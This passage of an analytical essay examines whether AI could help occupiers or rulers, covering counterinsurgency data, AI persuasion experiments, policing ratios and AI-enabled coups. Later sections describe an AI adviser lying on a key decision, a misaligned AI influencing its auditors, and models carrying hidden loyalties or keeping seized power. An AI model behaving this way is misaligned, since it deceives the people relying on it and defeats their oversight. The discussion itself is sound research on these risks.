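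Some people who come forward are lying. A false accusation is an easy way to get rid of a rival or a creditor, and an army that acts on it punishes an innocent person and makes enemies of his family. *Counterinsurgency Myths & Methods* (Lee, 2025) describes similar trouble for American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. People who could not keep their families safe tended to mislead the troops or avoid them, and some people made reports to settle scores or discredit the troops.

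### Mechanized armies and lost contact

In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) tested whether armies lose guerrilla wars because they lack local knowledge. They collected data on 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers won 81 percent of these wars before the First World War but only 40 percent afterwards. For other states, the figure fell from 80 to 33 percent. A standard index of national power, based on military strength, industry and population, was associated with victory in the earlier period but not in the later one, as the paradox of unrealized power describes.

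They blame a change in how armies are supplied. Nineteenth-century soldiers bought, requisitioned or stole their food from the people around them. These soldiers were often brutal, but they learned who held power locally and who was feuding with whom. A mechanized army needs fuel and spare parts from home. Its soldiers live on large bases and see villages from inside vehicles, so they know too little to tell rebels from bystanders.

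Lyall and Wilson measured mechanization by the number of soldiers per armored vehicle in each state's army the year before a war, and sorted the results into four levels. In 167 wars after 1917, going from the lowest level to the highest was associated with a fall of about half in the government's chance of winning, with other factors held constant. The 95 percent confidence interval for that fall is wide, from 7 to 89 percent. Since 1945, governments that used more than 25 helicopters have won 4 of 32 wars, and other governments have won 41 of 103. Foreign occupation and outside support for the rebels were also associated with failure, and had larger estimated effects.

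To see whether lost contact could be the reason, they compared two neighboring American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04:

| | 101st Airborne | 4th Infantry |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Vehicles | 296, mostly unarmored | 1,690, armored |
| Patrols per day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles (by a task force of 35,000 that included the division) |
| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
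| Insurgent attacks per day | 5 | The most of any division |
| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

Weekly tips to the 101st rose from none in May 2003 to about 370 in January 2004. The 4th Infantry Division detained whole villages because, according to the Army's Inspector General, its soldiers could not work out who mattered. A river divided the small city of Sharqat between the two divisions, and its mayor asked for the 101st to take over both halves.

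The comparison is only suggestive, as the authors acknowledge. The 4th Infantry's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace, where the Americans could expect a worse reception. Most of the internal records came from the 101st, and the interviews and survey covered at most a few dozen soldiers.

Later critics found cases that do not fit. *Force structure and counterinsurgency outcome* (2021) looks at Cyprus, where Britain fought the Greek Cypriot guerrillas of EOKA from 1955 to 1959. The 2009 data put Britain at the second-highest level of mechanization because they cover the entire British army. But the force in Cyprus had almost 31,000 soldiers by the end of 1956 and at most about 60 armored vehicles, all light scout cars. Greek Cypriot civilians still did not come forward with information. EOKA was fighting for a popular cause, union with Greece, and its spies in the police picked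 out officers for assassination. Britain then recruited police from the Turkish minority, few of whom spoke Greek.

Lee describes an opposite case, in which armor helped an army learn. When an American armored regiment took over the Iraqi city of Tal Afar in 2005, the units it replaced could no longer enter the city without unacceptable losses. Local informants were unreliable, and airborne and other sensors gave an incomplete picture. The regiment sent tanks through the streets to draw fire and locate the insurgents. It then took the city by force and set up 26 outposts inside it. After that, residents provided more and better information.

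Heavy armor may not make troops less discriminating either. Van Wie and Walden argue in *Excessive Force or Armored Restraint?* (2023) that armor makes it safer for a crew to wait before shooting. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* summarizes their data on battalions in Iraq from 2004 to 2008, which suggest that mechanized units caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot.

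The link between vehicles and defeat is therefore in doubt, but both sides' evidence fits Kalyvas's account. Residents talked to the 101st, and to the regiment in Tal Afar once it controlled the city, when they thought the troops could protect them, and stopped when they expected that protection to end. Officers of the 101st noticed that Iraqis stopped giving them information as their departure approached, because they did not trust the next division. An AI could at least remember every contact and promise from one division to the next, but the residents were worried about who would be guarding them.

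### Unread, unrecorded and hidden

Some of the knowledge a government lacks is already in its files, untranslated. On September 10, 2001, the US National Security Agency intercepted two messages in Arabic, "The match begins tomorrow" and "Tomorrow is zero hour", but didn't translate them until September 12. Today's AI could translate them in seconds, although neither message named a target. Translation should help occupiers in particular, since Lyall and Wilson found that since 1945 governments have done somewhat worse where the local population spoke more languages. But AI translation is weakest for small languages. A model that Meta released in 2022 handled about 200 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

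AI's ability to read everything also weakens Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a headquarters with *N* local managers that can process information from only *K* of them. Coordinating the units multiplies the value of each manager's effort by *λ*. Without headquarters, a manager can realize only a fraction *α* of that effort's value. If the managers are alike and their knowledge can be transferred, central control is sure to be better when

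*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α* × (*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

If *α* is one half and headquarters can keep track of only 10 of 100 shops, coordination has to make effort about 15 times as valuable to guarantee that central control is better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a factor of about 1.5 is enough.

Retailers have been moving in this direction for decades. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies headquarters sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock.

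Shop managers, though, are on the company's payroll, and customers rarely mind if Walmart learns which ice cream they like. Nobody lies in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, but central control still has a drawback, because a manager who does not own her shop has less reason to learn what the neighborhood wants. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect humans to remain better for some time at reading faces and handling rare cases, and local decisions to keep an advantage in periods of turbulence. An occupying force often has to read faces, handle rare cases and make decisions during turbulence.

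Other knowledge has never been written down, though anyone in the right place could observe it. Hayek held that the knowledge he had in mind "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". The economist Daron Acemoglu, in the Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, infers that even an all-powerful language model could not cope with it. This is too strong for anything a camera or phone can pick up. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that AI already learns unspoken skills from recordings of experts at work, and a half-empty truck is easy to see from the loading dock. The AI needs sensors and access, and one that was very good at hacking could get some of that access from phones people already carry.

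Watching everyone does not by itself solve the identification problem. Suppose 1,000 rebels live among a million people, and a system flags 99 percent of rebels and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 990 rebels and 9,990 innocent people, so about nine in ten of those flagged are innocent. If it wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 innocent people, about nine in ten of those flagged would be rebels. Better AI could therefore help a great deal, but only if rebels and bystanders behave differently in some way that the sensors detect.

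A harsh enough ruler may not care about detaining innocent people. In one week of June 2017, according to a leaked Chinese government bulletin, the surveillance platform in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. China already controlled the region and had police everywhere, so it could check phones and install cameras at will. It could also detain thousands of innocent people without driving others into a rebel army, because none existed. Xinjiang shows what AI can add to a state's existing control, but outsiders would need AI to do more because they would start without that control.

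The hardest knowledge to get is what people gain by hiding. Someone who knows that he is being watched can stop doing what the sensors pick up. Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan had no telephone or internet connection, and the CIA took almost ten years to find it, by tracing his courier. Even then its analysts were not sure that he was inside. A superintelligence might have made more of the same clues, and anyone who hides has to rely on a few people who can make mistakes. But if nothing gives the secret away, someone who knows it has to be willing to tell, out of self-interest or trust. (Whether an AI could talk people into it is a question of persuasion.)

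### What the theorems rule out

Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that there are mathematical limits on turning scattered private information into collective action, and that they bind any intelligence. He cites two theorems. Arrow's theorem, which came up earlier as a limit on satisfying everyone fairly, concerns preferences that the planner already knows. Suppose that three districts rank a road, a clinic and a well as follows:

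- North: road, clinic, well
- East: clinic, well, road
- South: well, road, clinic

Two of the three districts prefer the road to the clinic, two prefer the clinic to the well, and two prefer the well to the road. However well an AI understood the districts, it could not find the majority's favorite, because there isn't one. By Arrow's theorem, any voting rule that always produces a consistent ranking must let one person dictate the result, override a unanimous preference, or let the choice between the road and the clinic depend on what people think of the well.

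The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is closer to the problem of local knowledge, because it concerns whether people will report their preferences honestly. Suppose that nine villages vote on the same projects and the one with the most first-place votes wins. Four villages put the road first. Three put the clinic first. The last two want the well most, then the clinic, then the road. If everyone is honest, the road wins with four votes. If the last two villages pretend to want the clinic most, it wins with five, and they get their second choice instead of their last. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if people may rank three or more options in any order, and any option can win, then every voting rule that doesn't involve chance either sometimes gives someone a reason to lie or makes one person a dictator.

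But both theorems rule out only a perfect rule that works for every possible set of preferences, and a ruler may need only an adequate rule for his own case. He can also be the dictator whom the theorem allows. What people say they want then has no effect on the outcome, so they have no reason to lie, but he also learns nothing by asking them.

A ruler can even get honest reports if the problem is narrow enough. Suppose five villages must agree on how far away to put a garrison. Their favorite distances are 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 kilometers, and each likes a site less the further it is from its favorite. If the ruler announces that he will pick the middle answer, 5, nobody gains by lying. The village that wants 8 could claim to want 20, and the middle answer would still be 5. Payments can also encourage honesty. In an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidders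 do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. A superintelligence would probably be very good at designing such schemes.

An occupier mostly wants facts, such as where the rifles are, and he can check some of them. If a false accusation is worth $1,000 to the accuser and the fine for lying is $4,000, lying pays only when the chance of getting caught is below 25 percent. An AI that compared each tip with phone records and other tips could make catching a liar considerably more likely. This might not stop every malicious tip, but it could make tips reliable enough to use.

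Checking tips does less for the honest informant, who mainly fears what the rebels will do to him. An anonymous way to report would help, unless the rebels had spies among the people receiving the reports, as EOKA did. A stronger government may also make informing more dangerous. *Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl 2023) found that in civil conflicts from 1989 to 2016, more mechanized government forces did not kill more or fewer civilians, but the rebels fighting them killed more. Mehrl's explanation is that rebels who are losing ground use violence to get supplies and to stop people from helping the government. If AI made an occupier stronger in the same way, the occupier might have to offer informants more for each secret, and much of what they would want is protection, such as a guard outside their homes at night.

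## Persuasion

An AI that could talk people into cooperating would not have to pay them or guard their homes. Bostrom includes this ability in his "social manipulation" superpower. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes two strong versions of the claim before arguing against them. In one, the AI works out how to brainwash or extort the people who run a rival's nuclear command system, and perhaps the rival's leaders too. In the other, it quickly persuades a huge majority of a population of whatever its owner wants.

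Both versions require the AI to succeed at six steps. It has to reach its targets, hold their attention, win their trust, change their attitudes, get them to act on the change, and make the change last while others argue the opposite. If each step succeeded with 80 percent of the people remaining, about 26 percent would be left at the end (0.8⁶). Most experiments skip the first two steps because the researchers pay people to talk with the AI.

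### Opinions after one conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments. British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them toward a set position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, giving 76,977 responses. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

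The researchers also varied the models' instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling a model to recast the issue in moral terms that appeal to the listener did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. Giving the AI personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Current AI therefore persuades mainly by supplying a lot of arguments, and gains little from knowing whom it is talking to. A superintelligence might be much better at finding the right words for each person, but these experiments show little sign of that skill.

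The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the settings that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be the most persuasive, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16 percent. The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model instructed to make things up was no more persuasive. David Rand, a coauthor, suspects that models pushed to produce more facts run out of true ones and start inventing them. If he is right, a superintelligence with more knowledge would run out later, and might be both more persuasive and more accurate.

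Voters in a presidential race can be harder to move. In experiments that Hause Lin, Rand and others reported in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot two months before the 2024 election. According to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the American effect remained a month later, and they estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

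The biggest shift in opinion was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. AI seems to move opinions most when people have not already made up their minds, whereas an actor facing a determined opponent needs to persuade someone who has.

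### AI against paid human persuaders

A comparison between models and human persuaders is only fair if the humans are trying. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for getting them to choose a particular answer, right or wrong. Quiz takers chose that answer 67.5 percent of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it and 59.9 percent of the time when a human did. Without a persuader, people got 70 percent of the questions right. That fell to 62 percent when humans argued for wrong answers and to 55 percent when Claude did.

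Claude's lead began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. Once quiz takers had seen through one of its wrong arguments, they followed Claude 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. In the same situation, they followed human persuaders almost as often as before.

The human persuaders in that experiment had no special talent. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found much stronger opponents for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also hired professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and ran a tournament to find the most persuasive members of the public. AI beat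 every group:

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterward, the debaters included more facts in their messages, but AI still led by 4.1 points.

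When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Slowing the AI down also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. In text, AI beats experts because it can make more arguments in the same time. Speech would take away some of that advantage, since nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. Hackenburg and colleagues add that their human persuaders were strangers to the listeners, so the results may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts.

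### From opinion to action

Changing what people do is different from changing what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter a name and email address. In two studies, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

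The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it produced the fewest signatures of eight strategies. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did, so getting sympathizers to act looks easier than getting opponents to act.

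AI had an even larger lead over human professionals in raising donations. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave participants a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21.

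These effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who rated their opinions again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation study received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. This fading is a serious weakness for anyone who wants lasting obedience, but it may not matter to someone who needs a single signature, vote or payment.

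Even the actions in these studies required little sacrifice. A signature takes a minute, and participants donated from money they had just received. Nobody has shown that an AI can get people to desert their unit or inform on a cousin.

### Is there a ceiling?

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give the clearest estimate of how persuasion grows with a model's size. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive, so a hundredfold increase over the largest models of early 2025 would add only about 3.2 points. Later training, in which developers adjust a finished model's behavior, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

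Cheap methods also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had a small open model send that reply. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A large capability lead might therefore give its holder only a small lead in persuasion.

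Evidence from newer models is mixed. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four recent models persuaded people better than real campaign advertisements did, whereas older models had only matched the advertisements. But AI's effect stayed about the same across the three opinion studies that included the debaters and canvassers, which were run between October 2025 and spring 2026 and included newer models by the end. The effect did not grow rapidly over that half year, but the period is too short to establish a plateau.

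AI's present method is also limited by how fast people read. In a typical conversation of six turns, AI wrote about 1,800 words. At 240 words a minute, that takes over seven minutes to read, about half the length of the conversation. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained AI about 4 points. Tripling the number again would mean more than 100 claims and, at the same length per claim, over 5,000 words, which is more than most people could read in the time. Further gains would have to come from better arguments or more conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If they do, the limit on each conversation would matter little for an AI that people talk to every day.

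Proponents reply that experiments on current models can't show what later ones will do. Recent history supports them. A 2023 review found AI no more persuasive than people on average, and three years later AI beat world-champion debaters. But beating debaters is easier than persuading everyone. A listener with strong reasons to refuse may be beyond any persuader, just as a hopeless position is beyond even the best chess player in the world.

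### Why people resist

Fearon accepts that an AI that could get huge majorities "on the same page" would have godlike power, but he calls the idea "fanciful". He expects AI propaganda to leave people more skeptical and more divided, as he thinks social media already has. Weisiger doubts that any wording could get people to act against their core interests.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that evolution would not have left humans gullible, because others would have exploited them. This might explain why people are so hard to persuade. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and they consider whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. In his view, propaganda works best when it tells people what they are already inclined to think. Nazi antisemitic propaganda, for example, had the most effect in parts of Germany that were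 already antisemitic.

Experiments support Mercier on suspicion of motives. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two studies with 3,208 Americans, some of whom first read a short warning that AI can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in their opinions by about 48 percent. Also telling people which side the AI would take added no clear further protection. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who thought ChatGPT was politically biased were harder to talk out of economic misconceptions.

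However, the warning weakened persuasion without stopping it, and people were poor at judging the claims themselves. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied (the correlation was 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. So people may be better at distrusting an obvious enemy than at catching a falsehood. An occupying army's chatbot would face suspicion from the start, but one that seemed neutral might not.

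Weisiger's claim about core interests remains untested. The experiments used questions on which people could reasonably change their minds, and some of the issues in the *Science* study already had moderate public support. But the quiz suggests a way around his objection. Quiz takers still wanted to earn money, but they lost it because Claude convinced them that a wrong answer was right. Similarly, a general who believes a false report that he is surrounded may surrender because he thinks it serves his side's interests. The deception works only until he discovers it, but by then he may have given up his weapons.

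### Key people and trusted advisers

An AI might not need to persuade the public if it could persuade a few officials. Fearon concedes that if AI could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, he isn't sure what anyone could do about it.

Persuasion is more likely to work when any one of many officials will do than when a plan needs particular ones. Suppose that 200 officials each have access to a secret, and that the AI has an independent 2 percent chance of persuading each of them. It then has about a 98 percent chance of persuading at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). But if a plan needs three particular officials, its chance is only 8 in a million (0.02³). Failed attempts also carry a risk. If each approach has a 10 percent chance of being reported to the security services, the AI has only about a 12 percent chance of making 20 approaches without a report. Persuasion is therefore much better suited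 to stealing a secret than to taking over a command system that requires several people to agree.

Advisers have an easier task than propagandists, because their listeners come to them. Hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week. An official who asks one for advice each morning has given it access, attention and some trust, which covers the first three steps of the chain. The quiz suggests that people trust an AI less after catching it in a falsehood, but an adviser that told the truth for years and lied once, on the decision that mattered, might avoid that loss of trust. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned AI could influence the people who audit it.

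An AI acting for itself could influence officials in its own country who already rely on it. A state trying to influence a rival would first have to get the rival's officials to rely on its AI, or corrupt the one they already use. Governments can exclude a foreign adviser and ask several systems the same question. Those precautions help less if the systems share a hidden aim, or if an official has stopped checking the answers.

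### An election and a rebellion

Small effects can still decide a contest in which a narrow majority wins everything. Suppose 10 million people vote, and candidate A leads B by 50.5 percent to 49.5, or 100,000 votes. B wins if 50,001 of A's supporters switch. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about one in 25 American participants in the *Nature* study reported a change in voting intention after talking with the AI. If one in 25 of A's supporters switched to B after such a conversation, B would need about 1.25 million conversations to win. Conversations with all 5.05 million would move 202,000 votes and give B about 51.5 percent.

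Even this would take a big campaign, since many voters wouldn't want to spend time debating a chatbot. If B's campaign held the conversations a month before the election and only a third of the effect lasted, it would need about 3.75 million conversations. A's campaign could also warn voters or use its own AI. But B needs to persuade only a small share of voters, and the effect has to last only until election day.

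Suppose a foreign army occupies the same country. Of its 10 million adults, 6 million oppose the occupation, and 50,000 of them help a rebellion. If the occupier's AI talked to all the opponents and won over one in 25, 5.76 million people would still oppose the occupation and 48,000 would still help the rebels. The rebels could replace the 2,000 lost helpers by recruiting about one in every 2,900 of the remaining opponents. At the Canadian and Polish rate of one in ten, which didn't require anyone to accept an occupier's right to rule, the rebels would still have 45,000 helpers.

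These figures probably overstate how well an occupier's AI would persuade rebels. Active rebels have taken serious risks for their cause, so they should be harder to persuade than an undecided voter and less willing to talk with the enemy's AI. The occupier also has to keep its converts for as long as the war lasts, but the opinions in the experiments mostly drifted back within a year.

The occupier could instead try to get its existing supporters to report rebels or join the police. The petition experiments suggest that AI is better at this kind of mobilization, although fear of reprisals would hold people back here, as it did not in the experiments. The rebels could also use an open model small enough to run on a laptop to mobilize their own sympathizers, who outnumber the occupier's.

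## Manpower and dependence on other people

An occupier that can't persuade people to cooperate has to police them, which takes many soldiers and police who are willing to do the work. A ruler can fail because he has too few people or because they refuse his orders, and AI might solve one problem without solving the other.

### How many people it takes to police a country

The size of the force needed to keep order depends mostly on the number of inhabitants, not the number of rebels, as Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, argued. Villages need guards whether there are 100 guerrillas in the hills or 10,000. He compared the forces that governments had used in the past, counting police as well as soldiers:

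| Operation | Security personnel | Inhabitants | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission in Cambodia, early 1990s | 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| Indian Punjab, early 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
| Northern Ireland, over 25 years | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

The United States has about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people. After Germany surrendered in 1945, the American occupation zone needed about the same ratio.

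Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and not all of them were successes. But planners came to treat the top of the range as a rule that success takes 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016), Quinlivan applied this ratio to Iraq around the time of the 2003 invasion. For Iraq's 25 million people, it gave a requirement of 500,000 foreign troops. The United States never had more than about 170,000 there.

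Soldiers also need time at home between tours. Quinlivan calculated that if a third of an army is deployed at any time, on six-month tours, each soldier gets 12 months between tours. Keeping 500,000 troops in Iraq on that schedule would have taken an army of 1.5 million, about three times the active US Army of 2003. Robots need repairs, but they don't need such long breaks between deployments.

In *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested such troop-density rules on 171 campaigns since the First World War. He found no support for a threshold at 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants or any other common figure, and only a weak relationship between troop density and success. Governments may send more troops to wars that are going badly, which would hide some of the benefit of larger forces. Still, if Friedman is right, using robots to reach 20 per 1,000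 would neither guarantee an occupier's victory nor be necessary for it.

Foreign powers have often recruited much of their security forces locally. In Malaya, about 71,000 of Britain's 111,000 security personnel were police and special constables, most of them residents of the country. Such recruits provide the needed manpower, but they have their own views about whom to obey.

### Orders that nobody carries out

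Around 1550, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked how one man with only two eyes and two hands could oppress a million people. He answered that the tyrant uses the eyes and hands of his subjects. Five or six people near him control six hundred, who control six thousand, and so on, each profiting from the arrangement. If enough people stopped serving him, he would fall without anyone attacking him.

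In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp based a theory of resistance on the idea that a ruler depends on other people's obedience for soldiers, skilled workers, money and the means to punish people. Even to punish people who disobey, a ruler needs police who follow orders.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested the theory, starting with 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, according to the Harvard Gazette. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) updates this work and covers 565 completed campaigns to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. About 51 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

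Chenoweth's explanation is that nonviolent movements attract more people, from more parts of society, and so have more ways to win over those the regime relies on. In Serbia in 2000, security forces ignored orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, white business owners publicly backed the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. In Sudan in 2019, important groups stopped cooperating with the government. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports Chenoweth's best-known finding, that authoritarian governments have almost always given way when 3.5 percent of the population took part at a movement's peak. In a country of 25 million, that is 875,000 people, many more than the 500,000 security personnel needed under the rule of 20.

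These figures do not prove that refusal caused the victories, because people are more willing to protest when they sense that the soldiers won't shoot. A large crowd may partly be a sign that a regime is already weak. Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns keep their advantage after controlling for regime type, repression and military capacity, but the soldiers' earlier loyalty is hard to measure.

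Mass refusal has also become less effective. Since 2010, fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions and only 8 percent of violent ones have succeeded. According to the Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard's Ash Center, movements demanding democracy have failed about 90 percent of the time since 2010. Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010, and organizers came to rely on street demonstrations instead of strikes. Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. Chenoweth's data end in 2019, so rulers were already defeating a larger share of movements before they had today's AI.

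Bahrain shows how a ruler can avoid depending on the people he rules. Its government crushed a mass nonviolent movement in 2011. It had recruited many of its police and soldiers from abroad, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to help. Foreigners with no relatives in the crowd have less reason to disobey an order to fire on it, and family ties would not stop robots from firing either.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

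AI could take over the desk work of government before other kinds of government work. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people full time to watch a population of about 16 million. Copies of one model could read the mail, transcribe the calls and keep the files. The copies would also share any weakness, so if one refused an order or fell for a trick, the rest probably would too.

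Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), which Fearon cites, argues that replacing people in this way removes a basic check on power. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and many of them could refuse. If AI can do their jobs, the person seizing power no longer has to win them over. He can also have the AI built to obey only him, which nobody can do with a human army.

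This could happen openly, if a head of state ordered that military AI systems answer to him personally. It could also happen in secret, if someone at an AI company gave a model a hidden loyalty and the model passed it on to later models that it helped to train. If the army then bought those models, its robots would have a loyalty that their commanders didn't know about. A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had weaker systems.

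A coup would not require replacing the whole army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a few battalions have been enough in the past when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A small robotic force might also be enough, provided the human soldiers hesitated.

They propose building AI systems that can refuse orders, as the people they replace could. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties. Governments would require military AI to follow the law rather than one person, and would divide control of it among several people.

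One objection is that the plotter would still depend on the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power for him and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power it had seized. A ruler who replaces his generals with AI because they might betray him gains little if he can't tell whether the AI will betray him too.

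Before the plotter can replace soldiers and officials with robots, he needs officers to accept the machines, legislators to pay for them and engineers to build them. All of these people could refuse. But they would only be approving the next purchase of machines, usually for a good reason such as saving soldiers' lives, and might not notice the danger of a coup until they had lost their leverage.

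The argument also applies much better at home than abroad. Someone who seizes his own government takes over a state whose tax collectors and teachers will mostly keep working out of habit, which a foreign conqueror often can't count on.

### Ukraine's robots in 2026

Ukraine is short of infantry and has gone a long way toward replacing soldiers with machines. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) gives Defense Ministry figures showing that supply and evacuation missions by ground robots rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August. By October the figure was 31,398, or about 1,000 a day, according to *Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів* (Ганжа, 2026).

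Most of these robots carry supplies or evacuate people. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, those jobs make up about 95 percent of robot tasks and combat only 2 percent, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). The brigade's robots delivered 300 tons a month in January 2026, up from 30 a year earlier, and now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. In another case, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch him before a seventh brought him back alive. An army could not easily have accepted losing six human rescue teams in the same attempt.

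Robots do some of the fighting too. In 2024, commandos from several Ukrainian units raided the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of coast. When Ukraine returned in July 2026, an unmanned boat put an armed robot ashore instead. Ганжа reports that some robots already attack Russian positions on their own. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a larger test, in which Russian drones stopped the attack.

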